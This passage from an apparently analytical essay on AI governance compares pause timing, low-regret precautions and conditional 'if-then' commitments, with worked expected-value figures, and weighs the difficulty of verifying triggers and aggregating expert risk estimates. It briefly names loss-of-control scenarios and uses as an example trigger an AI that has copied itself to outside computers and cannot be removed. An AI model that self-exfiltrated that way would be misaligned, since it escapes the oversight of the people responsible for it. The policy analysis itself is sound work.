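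Early safety research helps only to the extent that its lessons apply to later models. If half of the safety knowledge stopped applying as models improved, Gan's policy would need safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. In a separate comparison of 12-month pauses, an immediate pause is best in the basic scenario. If half the knowledge stops applying and stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best pause starts in the tenth month and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. However, a late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

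### Precautions that both sides can accept

The optimist in the running example would give up at most 0.06 to halve the risk, so a precaution acceptable to both sides must be light. Measuring what AI systems can do and reporting incidents easily qualify. So does safety research on the scale Shulman and Thornley propose, if it is reasonably effective.

People who disagree about regulation often recommend the same light measures. Winter and Bullock think new technologies usually do more good than harm, and they oppose strict rules for now. They still support company reporting on models, legal protection for whistleblowers, government testing, and eventually independent audits. Such measures can burden companies very little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email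 every few months.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at RAND likewise favour investments that are useful whether very advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and ways to track AI's abilities. Fist, Khan and colleagues assessed the claims in the AI employees' letter about pacing and offered *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. These measures would regulate OpenAI, whose *blueprint for a federal framework* also calls for public institutions that can evaluate the most advanced AI.

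Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject forecasts of catastrophe as a basis for policy, agree with much of this. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they support early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. Both also contributed to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, although it doesn't recommend policies. They disagree with the pessimists mainly about restrictions on building and releasing AI.

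Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of agreement more formally in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They wrote scenarios for four threats (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks) and rated how much different government abilities would help in each. They ranked the abilities under several decision rules, including one that counted only the worst cases. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only abilities that could stop a crisis outright, which favoured containing AI systems already in use. The researchers did the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 abilities, so they put little weight on the exact order. The method could still help a divided government decide where to start.

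Winter and Bullock go too far in saying that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount on preparation. They argue that a 5% chance of helping would justify the money a thousand times over, but that depends on how much the preparation would help, and information that never changes a decision is worth nothing. Sarma and colleagues are more careful, warning that advocates can use the fear of being unprepared to justify almost any amount of precaution.

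By late 2026, several of these light measures were in force. California's SB 53 required leading developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risks and protected some employees who reported dangers. New York had passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In the European Union, a code of practice called for more detailed safety and security documents from companies. According to BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Twelve companies had published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, though most such efforts were still voluntary.

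### Promises that depend on what AI can do

Optimists and pessimists may both be able to accept a heavier precaution if it takes effect only when a particular danger appears. A promise to take such a precaution is called a conditional or "if-then" commitment. For instance, a company might promise to keep a model off the market if tests show that it can help novices make a biological weapon.

Suppose the optimist thinks there is only a 2% chance that AI will ever acquire a dangerous ability, and that a catastrophe could happen only if it did. A commitment to take modest precaution as soon as the ability appears would cost the optimist 0.02 on average (2% of 1) and prevent an expected loss of 0.06. The optimist values modest precaution today at −0.94, but should value the commitment at +0.04. If the pessimist thinks the ability is 80% likely, the commitment would cost 0.8 on average and prevent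 an expected loss of 10, for a value of +9.2, slightly better than the +9 from acting immediately. Both sides should accept the commitment, because they would bear the cost of precaution only if the ability appeared.

The trigger has to be something the optimist considers unlikely. If the optimist gave it more than a 6% chance, they would put the risk of catastrophe after the trigger below 2%, too low to justify modest precaution. This is a problem for triggers based on general ability, because many optimists expect AI to become extremely capable and trust society's defences to keep up. They might prefer a trigger based on a failure of those defences, such as an AI that had copied itself to outside computers and couldn't be removed. The pessimist would reply that it might be too late by then.

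Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each trigger to the harm it is meant to prevent. Security measures should respond to a model's capabilities before its release, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs and wages change, if the government has already built the means to deliver it. Their examples of events that should prompt a rethink are AI completing multi-week software projects without human help and AI automating more than half of AI research.

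### Agreeing that a trigger has been met

A conditional commitment works only if someone can verify that its condition has been met. Mengesha and colleagues note that companies' published thresholds differ considerably and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a company has crossed one. Both missed dangers and false alarms can end the agreement. In the example above, if tests missed the dangerous ability one time in ten, the commitment would be worth only +8.3 to the pessimist, who would rather take precaution now. If there were a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, the commitment would be worth about −0.06 to the optimist, who would refuse to sign.

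People can disagree about whether an event meets a rule's trigger even when the event itself is clearly observed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI system. Shortly afterward, on 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because the models were already public. That ruling affected only forecasts, but a dispute over a real trigger could involve billions of dollars.

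Laws have the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition. It makes this point about a proposed AI framework that uses the phrase "critical safety incident." The framework would also require the government to test each model before release, but the testers couldn't block a model, and the company could release it if the testers missed their deadline.

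Sarma and colleagues doubt that triggers should lead to automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically, and the importance of each was open to dispute at the time. Sarma and colleagues would use such indicators to organise regular reviews, without committing governments to specific responses. This approach avoids bad automatic decisions but gives up the main advantage of a conditional commitment, which is that people agree on the response before they know whom it will hurt.

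Companies that cross a threshold have reasons to reinterpret it, especially if a competitor has already done so. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. He also cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough as a group to avert a disaster. When players weren't sure where the danger point lay, contributions collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to hold back.

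Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act and what they would do. Some might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. A registry would make broken promises easier to see, although someone would still have to rule that a promise had been broken.

In climate policy, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) establishes what scientists agree on. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) finds no established equivalent for AI and suggests that NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, take on the task. The *International AI Safety Report* gathers evidence but isn't designed to resolve disagreements. But the IPCC takes years to produce each main report, and a decision about a new AI model might have to be made within days.

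The AI Futures Project would give the decision to several outside assessors with the same access as a company's employees, and take a weighted average of their risk estimates. This is quick and gives a definite answer, but the group warns that companies would put pressure on the assessors and that a hostile government could abuse the system. It also raises again the problem of how to weight experts who disagree. Suppose the limit is 1% a month, and an optimistic assessor estimates 0.02% while a pessimistic one estimates 2.5%. With equal weights, the average is 1.26%, so the company must slow down. If the government appoints a second optimist who also estimates 0.02%, the average falls to 0.85% and the company can carry on, although nobody has learned anything new about the model.
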